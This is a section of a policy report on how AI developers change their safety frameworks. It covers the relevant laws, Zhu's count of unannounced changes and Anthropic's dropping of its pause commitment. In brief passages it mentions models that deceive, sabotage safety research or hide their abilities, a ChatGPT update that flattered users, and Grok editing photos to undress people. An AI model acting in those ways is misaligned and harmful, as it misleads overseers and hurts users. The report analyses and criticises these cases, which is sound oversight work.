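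### Where the scores mislead

SaferAI gave Meta a slightly higher overall score than Google DeepMind, 21% to 20%, but Meta scored well below Google DeepMind in the Future of Life Institute's index. Stelling and colleagues explain that they graded only explicit commitments, and Google DeepMind often uses phrases such as "if deemed necessary". Other assessments also give credit for safety research and published test results. SaferAI's scores are more useful here for a reader who wants to know what a company has committed to do.

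Agreement between the two assessments is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the index took its framework indicators from SaferAI and used evidence SaferAI had collected. The index's own experts did the grading.

That evidence can also contain mistakes. For example, the grading sheet for OpenAI describes the Safety and Security Committee as able to reverse a decision, but the Preparedness Framework gives that power only to the full board. The difference matters to anyone asking whether the committee could stop a release alone.

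A company can score well for commitments it doesn't keep. In the SaferAI study, xAI scored 75% for its commitments to tell the public about risks, the same as Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Yet it had released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report test results, despite a commitment to share such results. A company can also score badly despite strict internal rules if its public document is short. Google DeepMind could be such a company. Even so, its low score correctly reflects that outsiders can't hold it to rules they haven't seen.

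The scores also go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues graded Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company has since replaced several times, and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework. Meta's framework of April 2026, which names a director for risk, would probably score higher on governance than the 15% Meta received. The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so its grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July or OpenAI's two pauses, which showed more about how OpenAI handles risk than most of the clauses the experts graded.

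## What the law requires when a safety policy changes

California can fine a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework, but state law doesn't require the developer to consult anyone before rewriting that framework. The newer laws in New York and Illinois don't either. The EU's Code of Practice gives more detail on how a company should organise itself, but it also lets the company choose who must agree to a change. In all four places, the company's main duty is to disclose the new text and explain it afterwards.

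| | California SB 53 | EU Code of Practice | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | Companies bound from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, framework duties from January 2028 |
| Regular review | Yearly | At least every 12 months | Yearly | Yearly |
| After a change | Publish new text and justification within 30 days | Give the AI Office the new text, with a changelog, within five business days | As in California | As in California |
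| Consultation before a change | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

These duties concern severe risks, so they usually don't require a company to explain changes to its rules on erotic stories or political campaigning. However, SB 53 requires a developer that releases a new frontier model to publish the general restrictions on its use, which gives outsiders a dated record. The developer needn't explain why the restrictions differ from those on its previous model.

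### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Only developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must publish a safety framework.

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including how it updates the framework, what triggers an update, and what "internal governance practices" ensure that staff carry out the framework's processes. The law doesn't specify what those practices should be. A company whose chief executive alone approves every change would probably meet this requirement by saying so in the framework.

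It is still unclear how much detail California will expect. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists this among the choices the state must make in carrying out the law. It describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the power to check their claims. Officials could therefore ask for a fuller account of who decides, but they would have a weak basis for demanding that someone else decide.

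A company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The change can take effect before the company publishes it, which Anthropic's own rule for the RSP doesn't allow. The law doesn't define "material modification", as *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) points out, so the company is the first to judge whether it must publish anything.

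The justification doesn't have to mention objections. Suppose a company raises the threshold at which it must add safeguards, and its safety team opposes this in writing. The company could truthfully explain that new evidence supported the higher threshold without mentioning the team's opposition. Claiming that the team had agreed would be riskier, because the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

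Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company that has to publish a framework, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

The law can still make a promise to consult enforceable. A company has to comply with its own framework. If the framework requires the board to approve changes after hearing from an outside trust, a chief executive who skipped both steps would expose the company to a penalty. But the board could follow that procedure once to remove the requirement, and the chief executive could then make the next change alone.

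SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a developer and a federal body, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A company that relaxed a safeguard for a federal customer might therefore not have to give California an explanation.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes safety duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can sign the Code of Practice to show how they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, according to METR's (2026) comparison of the laws, updated in July. Meta declined, so it must show compliance another way.

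Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out the duties for changing a framework:

- The company assesses its framework at least every 12 months after putting a model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reason to think the framework is inadequate or that staff aren't following it.
- The assessment covers whether the framework suits the company's models over the next 12 months. It also records any failures to follow the framework and the reasons for them.
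- Each update includes a version number, a date and a changelog describing how and why the framework changed.
- The company gives the European AI Office the full, unredacted text within five business days of the update being "confirmed".

A company may have to assess a model early if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the model's risks are unacceptable. The Hugging Face breach may well qualify. OpenAI could argue that its public products had safeguards the test models lacked, but the Code's duties also cover models during development.

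Under the Code, a signatory's framework must describe the process for updating it, including how the company will determine that an update is "confirmed", meaning that it has received the approvals the company's own procedures require. A signatory therefore needs some approval process, but the approver can be the chief executive, the board or somebody else. The requirement to describe the process makes it odder that OpenAI names no approver in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote partly to meet the Code.

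Outsiders have even less of a guarantee of being consulted. A signatory must state whether input from outside actors, including governments, influences its decisions to go ahead with a model and, if so, by what process, but it can answer that no such input does. The Code's introduction recognises the importance of engaging experts and lay people from civil society, but it doesn't require signatories to consult them about a policy change.

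The Code is more demanding about responsibilities inside the company. Its model arrangement closely resembles the three lines model from banking:

| Responsibility | Who could hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or another independent body |
| Managing the risks | Executives in charge of research or products |
| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive with no responsibility for research or products |
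| Checking that it is adequate | Internal audit, with outside help as appropriate |

A company that adopts all of this, where appropriate to its risks, is presumed to meet the Code's requirement for clear responsibilities, but it can propose other arrangements. Nobody in the table automatically gets a veto over a new framework, although a well-informed board committee would find it much easier to object.

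The Code also asks companies to let staff challenge decisions about risk. It gives examples of signs of a healthy culture, including anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. A company could show all of these signs and still overrule the staff who object.

Unlike the public in California, the AI Office can judge the content of the new rules. Signatories must keep their frameworks up to the state of the art and determine that a model's risks are acceptable before selling it. The office could therefore challenge a weaker framework even if the company followed every step in approving it.

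Suppose the company in the microbe example has a framework that bans explaining how diseases spread, and the chief executive approves deleting the ban on Monday, 1 March 2027. The AI Office must have the new text by 8 March. Californians might have to wait until 31 March for the new text and a justification. In Europe, the public might get only a summary, since the Code requires publication only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

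### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text introduced in the New York State Senate (2026) repeats California's yearly review and 30-day rule almost word for word. However, under New York's version, companies must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million after a first violation.

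A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act. It can write regulations and may consider requiring companies to send it their frameworks. It could probably also use regulations to get more information about how companies change them. Requiring companies to consult someone would be harder to justify, because the act's suggestions for further rules are all about reporting and publication.

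Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first of the state laws to require a yearly independent audit. The framework and audit duties begin in 2028, and the penalties match New York's.

The audit is the most promising addition for finding out who agreed to a change. Auditors must get access to the materials they reasonably need, and they must report material departures from the law's requirements, including the requirement that a company follow its own framework. If the framework promised a board vote on every amendment, the auditor could check whether each vote took place. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires auditors to assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff responsible for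 compliance.

METR interprets the audit as a check on procedure, much like the yearly review under Anthropic's RSP. The law does not require the auditor to judge whether a model is safe. The public gets a redacted copy of the audit report.

All three state laws could lose their force. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the US federal government has actively opposed state regulation of the most advanced AI, while similar bills have appeared in Michigan and Massachusetts. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a compromise in which, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override the states.

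OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the Hugging Face breach, it asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

### Protection for staff who report

California gives its strongest protection to employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer can't punish them for reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, their manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

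Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. They don't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

This is the closest California comes to giving staff a right to escalate an objection. Anthropic's channel under the RSP is for breaches of the policy, but an employee can use the legal channel to report a danger even if nobody has broken a rule. An employee could therefore use it to report a proposed change that they thought would expose the public to a biological attack, but probably not one they merely thought unwise. A quarterly report might reach the directors weeks after the change took effect.

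If a case reaches court, the employee must first show that reporting probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because companies rarely write down that they dismissed someone for complaining.

Other employees in California, such as a product policy manager with no role in catastrophic risk, rely on the state's general whistleblower law. METR explains that this law protects employees who report a suspected violation of a law, including SB 53. It wouldn't cover the manager's objection to a lawful change in a self-harm policy.

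Illinois broadly copies California's protections and adds one that doesn't limit who can receive disclosures, so it may cover disclosures to the press. New York's RAISE Act has no protection of its own for staff who report. In Europe, staff whose contracts fall under EU law have enforceable rights under the Whistleblowing Directive, and they can contact the AI Office through an online tool.

### Company law and employee consultation

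General company law adds limited duties for directors. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, as is OpenAI's main business. Delaware law puts the board in charge of a company but lets it delegate most decisions to executives. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's central risks. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's suit against the directors of an ice cream maker to proceed after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the board appeared to have had no system for monitoring food safety.

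By analogy, an AI company's directors would be wise to have a regular source of information about dangerous models. But a board can have one and still let the chief executive rewrite the safety policy. The duty is also hard to enforce, because shareholders generally have to show that directors acted in bad faith, and poor judgement is not enough.

European rules on employee consultation have limited relevance to changes in safety policy. A 2002 EU directive, 2002/14/EC, requires medium-sized and large employers to inform and consult employees' representatives about threats to jobs and about decisions likely to cause substantial changes in how work is organised. Letting a chatbot answer more questions about microbes wouldn't normally trigger this duty. Moving or disbanding a safety team in a European office might, because it would change people's jobs. Some countries give employees stronger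 rights, but these also mostly concern working conditions.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 faced its first public test within weeks of taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required.

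The disputed clause concerns protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project read it as requiring these protections for any model with a High cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that they were needed only when that rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the company called its wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model.

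OpenAI also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. It based this on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The company admitted it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project thought this uncertainty counted against OpenAI, especially because an earlier, less capable model had already led public rankings for completing tasks alone. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

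OpenAI's reply is evidence that it consulted the Safety Advisory Group about the model's autonomy. It doesn't show whether anyone asked the group about the company's reading of the clause, or whether the group agreed with that reading.

The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence, because a company that finds its rule ambiguous can clarify it before a release that depends on its meaning. OpenAI had no change to justify if its reading was correct, but if the Midas Project's was, OpenAI effectively narrowed the rule in a safety report when the rule was about to become a burden.

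Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could easily have avoided this accusation by amending the framework before the release and publishing a justification within 30 days. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, said the law basically requires companies to adopt a plan of their choice and be honest about it, "changing it as needed".

California has not announced a finding or a penalty over the complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation. In September, Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quoted the attorney general as saying his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, but the remark doesn't establish that his office was investigating this release.

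### One framework for the law, another by choice

OpenAI published its legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, three months after the complaint. OpenAI described the older Preparedness Framework as including practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic has a similar pair of documents, the RSP and a Frontier Compliance Framework.

A good argument for keeping voluntary safety policies separate from legal requirements is that a company can then commit to something difficult without being penalized each time it narrowly fails. If every promise carried a possible fine, lawyers would advise the company to promise less. Anthropic once finished a set of tests three days late under its Responsible Scaling Policy, and a similar delay under a legal framework could be a violation.

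The drawback is that a company can put its best consultation rules in the document that is harder to enforce. For example, if only the Frontier Compliance Framework counts under SB 53, California may be unable to penalise Anthropic for amending the RSP without consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anyone repeating the Codex complaint today would first have to show that the law still binds OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework.

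California could reasonably reply that the voluntary documents also fit SB 53's definition of a framework, which is "documented technical and organizational protocols" for dealing with catastrophic risks. The law's ban on misleading statements also applies whichever document contains them. But a company could answer that it has clearly designated one document for legal purposes, and the wording of the law doesn't settle the matter.

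Having separate voluntary and legal frameworks also makes changes harder to follow. If a company deletes a safeguard only from its voluntary framework, the safeguard remains legally binding, and the company might not have to justify the deletion to California. If it deletes the safeguard only from the legal framework, it must explain why, and the public has to rely on the company's voluntary promise.

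In its legal document, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update, which is more than SB 53 requires. Zhu found that the changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but that Anthropic had removed the first three from the site where it publishes the document. Readers therefore can't check Anthropic's account of its changes against the earlier texts.

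## What comparisons of old and new safety policies show

When a company keeps its old policies online, anyone can compare them with the new ones and check what the company said about the changes. Zhu did this for AI developers' safety frameworks in September 2026 and found that the companies had clearly identified only about a third of the important changes.

### How Zhu counted changes

Zhu collected 43 versions of frameworks from twelve developers, including nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Five developers had only one labelled version. For the other seven, Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments. A commitment is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, however weakly, so statements that use "may" count as well as those that use "must".

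Zhu classified each commitment as kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, moved to another document, or new. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what the commitment covers, when it applies, who carries it out, how firmly it binds the company, what the company will publish, or what must follow from a test result. Rewording a commitment without changing its strength didn't count.

When a policy dropped an item from a list, Zhu counted the change as material if the list began with "including" but not if it began with "such as", because Zhu treated the first kind of list as part of the promise and the second as only an illustration. If a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu recorded it as weakened.

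Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, usually a changelog or an announcement, and gave each material change one of these labels:

- Announced: someone who read only the account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.
- Partly announced: the account names the commitment, or a recognisable group it belongs to, but not the direction or substance of the change.
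- Silent: the account doesn't identify the change even as part of a group.

For example, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and the 2026 version changed this to at least every twelve. In the changelog, Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence". Zhu labelled the change partly announced, because readers could tell that the interval had changed but not that it had doubled.

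There are two rates for each revision, depending on whether a partial announcement is good enough:

Strict silent rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes

Lenient silent rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Anthropic made 86 material changes to its RSP between version 2.2 and version 3.0. Zhu labelled 28 of them announced, 31 partly announced and 27 silent. The strict rate, which counts both partly announced and silent changes, is therefore 67% (58 of 86), and the lenient rate, which counts only silent changes, is 31% (27 of 86).

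One of the unannounced changes removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. Another change, to testing, was only partly announced. Anthropic had promised a full assessment after a fourfold increase in a model's effective computing power, or after six months of improvements to the model. The company announced that it would publish Risk Reports every three to six months, but not that it had dropped the promise to run an assessment after a fourfold increase in computing power.

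Even a change labeled "announced" may not have been specifically mentioned in the announcement. Anthropic had promised to delete a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, as a last resort on security, but later removed that promise. The announcement didn't mention deletion, but Zhu still counted the removal as announced because Anthropic had explained in general terms that it was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments".

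### How much the companies left out

Companies published accounts of eight of the twelve revisions. Those eight revisions made 392 material changes, of which 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. In the last column of the table, "loosened" means the company weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent (strict) | Silent (lenient) | Changes to existing commitments that loosened them |
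|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 15% | 82% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% | 93% |
| OpenAI beta to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% | 94% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% | 74% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 11% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% | 46% |
| Microsoft version 1 to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 25% | 73% |

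xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so readers had to find all 88 material changes themselves.

Companies that published a list of changes had a strict rate of 61%, slightly better than the 70% for those that described the revision in prose, but eight revisions are too few to rule out chance. Length didn't seem to help much. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 had more than 14,000 words but only three separate items.

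The most complete accounts were redlines, marked-up copies that show every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions of the RSP, but not for version 3.0, the largest revision. Zhu checked the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that it marked all five material changes. Someone who read only the two prose accounts would have missed two of those changes on the strict reading. The table leaves out the redlined revisions, so Anthropic's record is better than its two rows suggest.

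Commitments about governance, such as who oversees a decision, are the most relevant to who can change a policy. They had the highest strict rate of the nine subjects Zhu tracked, at 78%, but Zhu didn't test whether the differences between subjects could be due to chance.

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The April 2025 version kept only a clause that left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentioned the removal. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds had described AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024. The company removed the number and said in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

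### Do companies hide the changes that look bad?

Of the 306 material changes that companies made to existing commitments, 230 (75%) loosened them. These figures exclude 173 commitments that companies added. If each addition counts as a strengthening, loosening makes up slightly less than half of all material changes. Companies have been replacing old promises with new ones, but we can't tell from a count whether the new ones are worth as much, because ending a promise to pause and lengthening the gap between meetings each count as one change.

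On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings went unmentioned, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu thinks this fits decoupling, in which the formal structure is largely for show, better than structural secrecy, which would explain the omissions but not why they favour the company.

That interpretation seems too strong. On the lenient reading, the gap shrinks to 33% against 30%, so companies mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about the direction of the weakenings. They might do this to look good, but it might also happen because the people who write announcements are enthusiastic about the new measures, or because a positive word such as "sharpened" accurately describes only some of the changes under a heading. Zhu's statistical test also treats the changes as independent, although the same small group may have written every change in a revision and the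 account of it.

### How far to trust the coding

Zhu wrote the codebook, applied it and settled the disputed cases. No other person coded the documents independently. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help with the first pass and to do all the checking. Zhu repeated the first pass three times and re-examined the 249 commitments for which any run produced a different label from the existing one. Fresh copies of the model then labelled those commitments again without seeing the earlier answers. Afterwards, two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty.

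In that last check, the models' answers closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. They matched much less on whether a company had announced a change, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

After the re-examination and then the blind check, the strict rate fell slightly, from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30% because Zhu relabelled many silent changes as partly announced. The finding that companies failed to announce most changes clearly is therefore much more reliable than any exact figure for changes they didn't mention at all.

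All the coders used the same codebook, so their agreement can't show that its definitions are right. Claude also judged its own maker's policies alongside those of competitors. Zhu has published every label with the passages it was based on, so readers can check for bias.

Zhu uses "silent" only to describe what readers could learn, and doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide a change. No one has done a comparable study of other industries, so it's hard to know whether 64% is unusually bad.

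### The end of Anthropic's pause commitment

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic did announce the version's best-known change, the end of the company's general commitment to pause.

The first RSP, in 2023, committed Anthropic to pausing training or delaying release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to meet their safety requirements. Version 2.0 softened this commitment in October 2024. If required safeguards weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk", and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve substitutes that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in the changelog, which described Anthropic as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards. Version 2.2 still contained a promise to pause training if a model's abilities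 exceeded the security around it.

Anthropic's policy had also always included an exception. According to GovAI, in 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically speed up research. It will delay if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic needs time to match them. Neither promise applies if several companies have similarly capable models and one of them lacks strong safety measures, which is roughly the situation Anthropic says it is preparing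 for.

Anthropic kept the protections it already had, including filters against chemical and biological weapons, so GovAI concludes that it lowered none of its existing safeguards. Zhu finds that 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments loosened them. Both findings can be true because much of what Anthropic gave up concerned models it had not yet built. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them, but now starts from weaker ones that it will raise if rivals raise theirs or if it is well ahead.

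### Why Anthropic said it changed the policy

Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. According to Anthropic's announcement, the test results were too ambiguous for that. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards for later models looked impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

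Anthropic could have kept its commitment by defining the future safeguards so loosely that it would easily meet them. It said this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit.

Anthropic also cited competition, arguing in the policy that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's summary, *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*.

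Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting, gives a further reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under the old rules, declaring that a model had crossed one of the later thresholds would have forced Anthropic to pause or slow down, which would have badly hurt the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models had not crossed them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. In his view, the old policy worked well when it set a difficult but reachable goal. It got many departments to cooperate on filters that resist attempts to trick the model, which he thinks would not otherwise have happened. He thinks the later goals were so hard to reach that staff could only try things that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope.

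### Who took part in the decision

Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, as an adviser reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer. He began pushing for the new version in February, so the revision took about a year.

Karnofsky reports a fair amount of debate inside Anthropic about whether public goals would motivate people as strongly as the threat of a pause. When his team set those goals, it asked who would have to do the work and whether those people thought it was possible. He also showed drafts privately to a number of people, and many questioned how Anthropic was presenting the change. He doesn't say who these readers were, how many staff objected, or whether any objection changed the text.

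The board's role is clear only at the final approval. According to Slashdot's summary of the TIME report, chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the policy unanimously. The board also had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's post describes the trust's views. A unanimous vote could mean that the directors were persuaded early, won changes to the draft, or asked few questions.

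Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a director. A commenter on his post complained that hardly anyone was discussing the financial interests of those defending the change. The family connection is a good reason to want the trust's view on the record, since its members are supposed to have no financial stake in the company. It doesn't make Karnofsky's arguments wrong, and he had favoured exceptions for careless competitors since 2023.

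### Critics and a mixed verdict

The most specific complaint came from Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP was binding and that he should hold the company to its thresholds. He accepted that the text had always allowed revisions, but objected that employees had dismissed people who predicted this revision.

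Habryka pointed to an exchange with Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. Hubinger replied that the policy plainly did specify when Anthropic would pause, and that he had only been correcting a claim that it didn't, not promising that the text would stay the same. Karnofsky thought the wider complaint was probably partly true, but said he had seen few details of who had promised what to whom.

Another commenter argued that if the prospect of a pause put pressure on staff to understate risks, as Karnofsky had said, that was a reason to doubt whether Anthropic could govern itself. The commenter added that the company had responded by removing the consequence. Karnofsky answered that he meant psychological pressure, like the reluctance to admit a mistake, rather than pressure from executives. The distinction is fair but doesn't fully answer the objection. A company that finds it hard to judge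 its own models honestly could also have someone else judge them, and version 3.0 required outside review only in narrow circumstances.

A third commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed to the EU Code's rule that a model's risks must be acceptable before a company goes ahead. That rule still applies to Anthropic, although the company is the first to judge what is acceptable.

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic was unlikely to have paused anyway, and that admitting this was better than leaving in place a promise it would break. They particularly liked the Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company. They still thought that dropping the commitment to pause made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would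 copy the looser promises without the extra openness. They also suggested commitments that would have demanded little of Anthropic, such as requiring the board's approval before it releases any model above a certain level of ability.

OpenAI's conduct six months later is slight evidence against the view that companies won't keep such promises. In August it paused some of the work on Astra. The pause was short, but the written commitment to halt at the Critical level seems to have had some effect.

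### Learning from experience, or giving in to competition?

Anthropic's defenders say version 3.0 repairs a badly designed first attempt, while its critics say the company abandoned a promise as keeping it became a disadvantage. Both could be right, since Anthropic may well have learned that the commitment was unworkable, and competition was a large part of the reason.

The timing is inconclusive. Karnofsky began arguing for the change a year before it happened, which suggests no single launch prompted it. But he also writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the later thresholds within two years, so they could anticipate the burden that crossing them would bring.

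Internal records would help more. The case for an honest redesign would be stronger if Anthropic's assessments from early 2026 showed that its next models were nowhere near triggering a pause, and the critics' case would be stronger if they showed that a pause was months away. Knowing which alternatives the company rejected would also help. Requiring the board to approve the riskiest releases would have put the company at little disadvantage to competitors, so if someone proposed this and management refused, a wish for more discretion would explain the change better than competition would. The views of the safety staff and the trust matter too, because people who wanted the policy to work were well placed to judge whether it was failing.

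Anthropic's later behaviour is another way to test why it changed its rules. If the old rules discouraged staff from admitting risks, staff should admit them more readily in the new Risk Reports. If competition is driving the changes, we should see Anthropic keep loosening whichever rule is about to hold it back. The July 2026 change to its threshold for automated research could fit that pattern. The pause in releases that it announced in November is evidence against competition as the cause, because no rule in the RSP appears to have required the pause.

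### A duty to list every change

Zhu argues that the kind of general statement that left a third of the changes only partly announced can satisfy both California's requirement that companies justify material changes and the EU Code's requirement that they provide a changelog. The strict silent rate was 60% for the three revisions published before California's law took effect and 67% for the five published after. Eight revisions are far too few to show that the law had no effect, but there is no sign yet that it has helped.

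Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and its direction (stronger or weaker), in a form that readers can check against the text. For the RSP's testing trigger, an entry might read, "Removed: full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective computing power. Weaker." Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy this requirement. That seems too lenient, because the direction was missing for two of the five changes in the redline Zhu traced.

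The main difficulty is that companies would decide which changes are material and whether each one strengthens or weakens the policy. Anthropic could reasonably describe Risk Reports as a stronger replacement for its old assessments, while Zhu coded the change to the testing trigger as a weakening. With a list, regulators and independent researchers would at least know which changes to examine, and they could challenge the companies' labels. The European AI Office already receives every update from the companies that signed the Code, so it could make its own list now.

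A complete list of changes would still not show how the company reached its decision. For version 3.0, the list would have had 86 entries, 56 of which loosened existing commitments. An adviser to the officer responsible for the policy had pushed for the change and led the drafting, and he thought it would reduce risk. A reader who saw only the list might assume instead that the company's commercial side had overruled its safety staff. Other safety staff may have disagreed with the adviser, and the trust may have supported him or objected. To find out, readers would need the company to publish whom it consulted on the main changes, what they recommended and whether the final text followed their advice.

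## Case reports on chatbot content and behaviour

Companies rarely publish who objected to a policy change, but journalists have reconstructed some of these disputes from leaked documents and interviews with staff. Four of the best-known cases concern what a chatbot may say or show. OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations, and it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. Meta wrote rules that let its chatbots flirt with children, and xAI's chatbot Grok edited photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. These harms mostly fall outside the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks cover, so the approval procedures in those frameworks didn't apply.

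### OpenAI's plan to allow erotica

OpenAI's staff were arguing about chatbot content and behaviour before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 the company's technology powered Replika, an app for creating AI companions, and many users fell in love with their companions or had sexual conversations with them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes the debate that followed in memos and on Slack. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, found that the technology sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance when she tested it with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. She and some colleagues thought Replika's use of it was risky, while others argued that adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually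 stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for "adult content".

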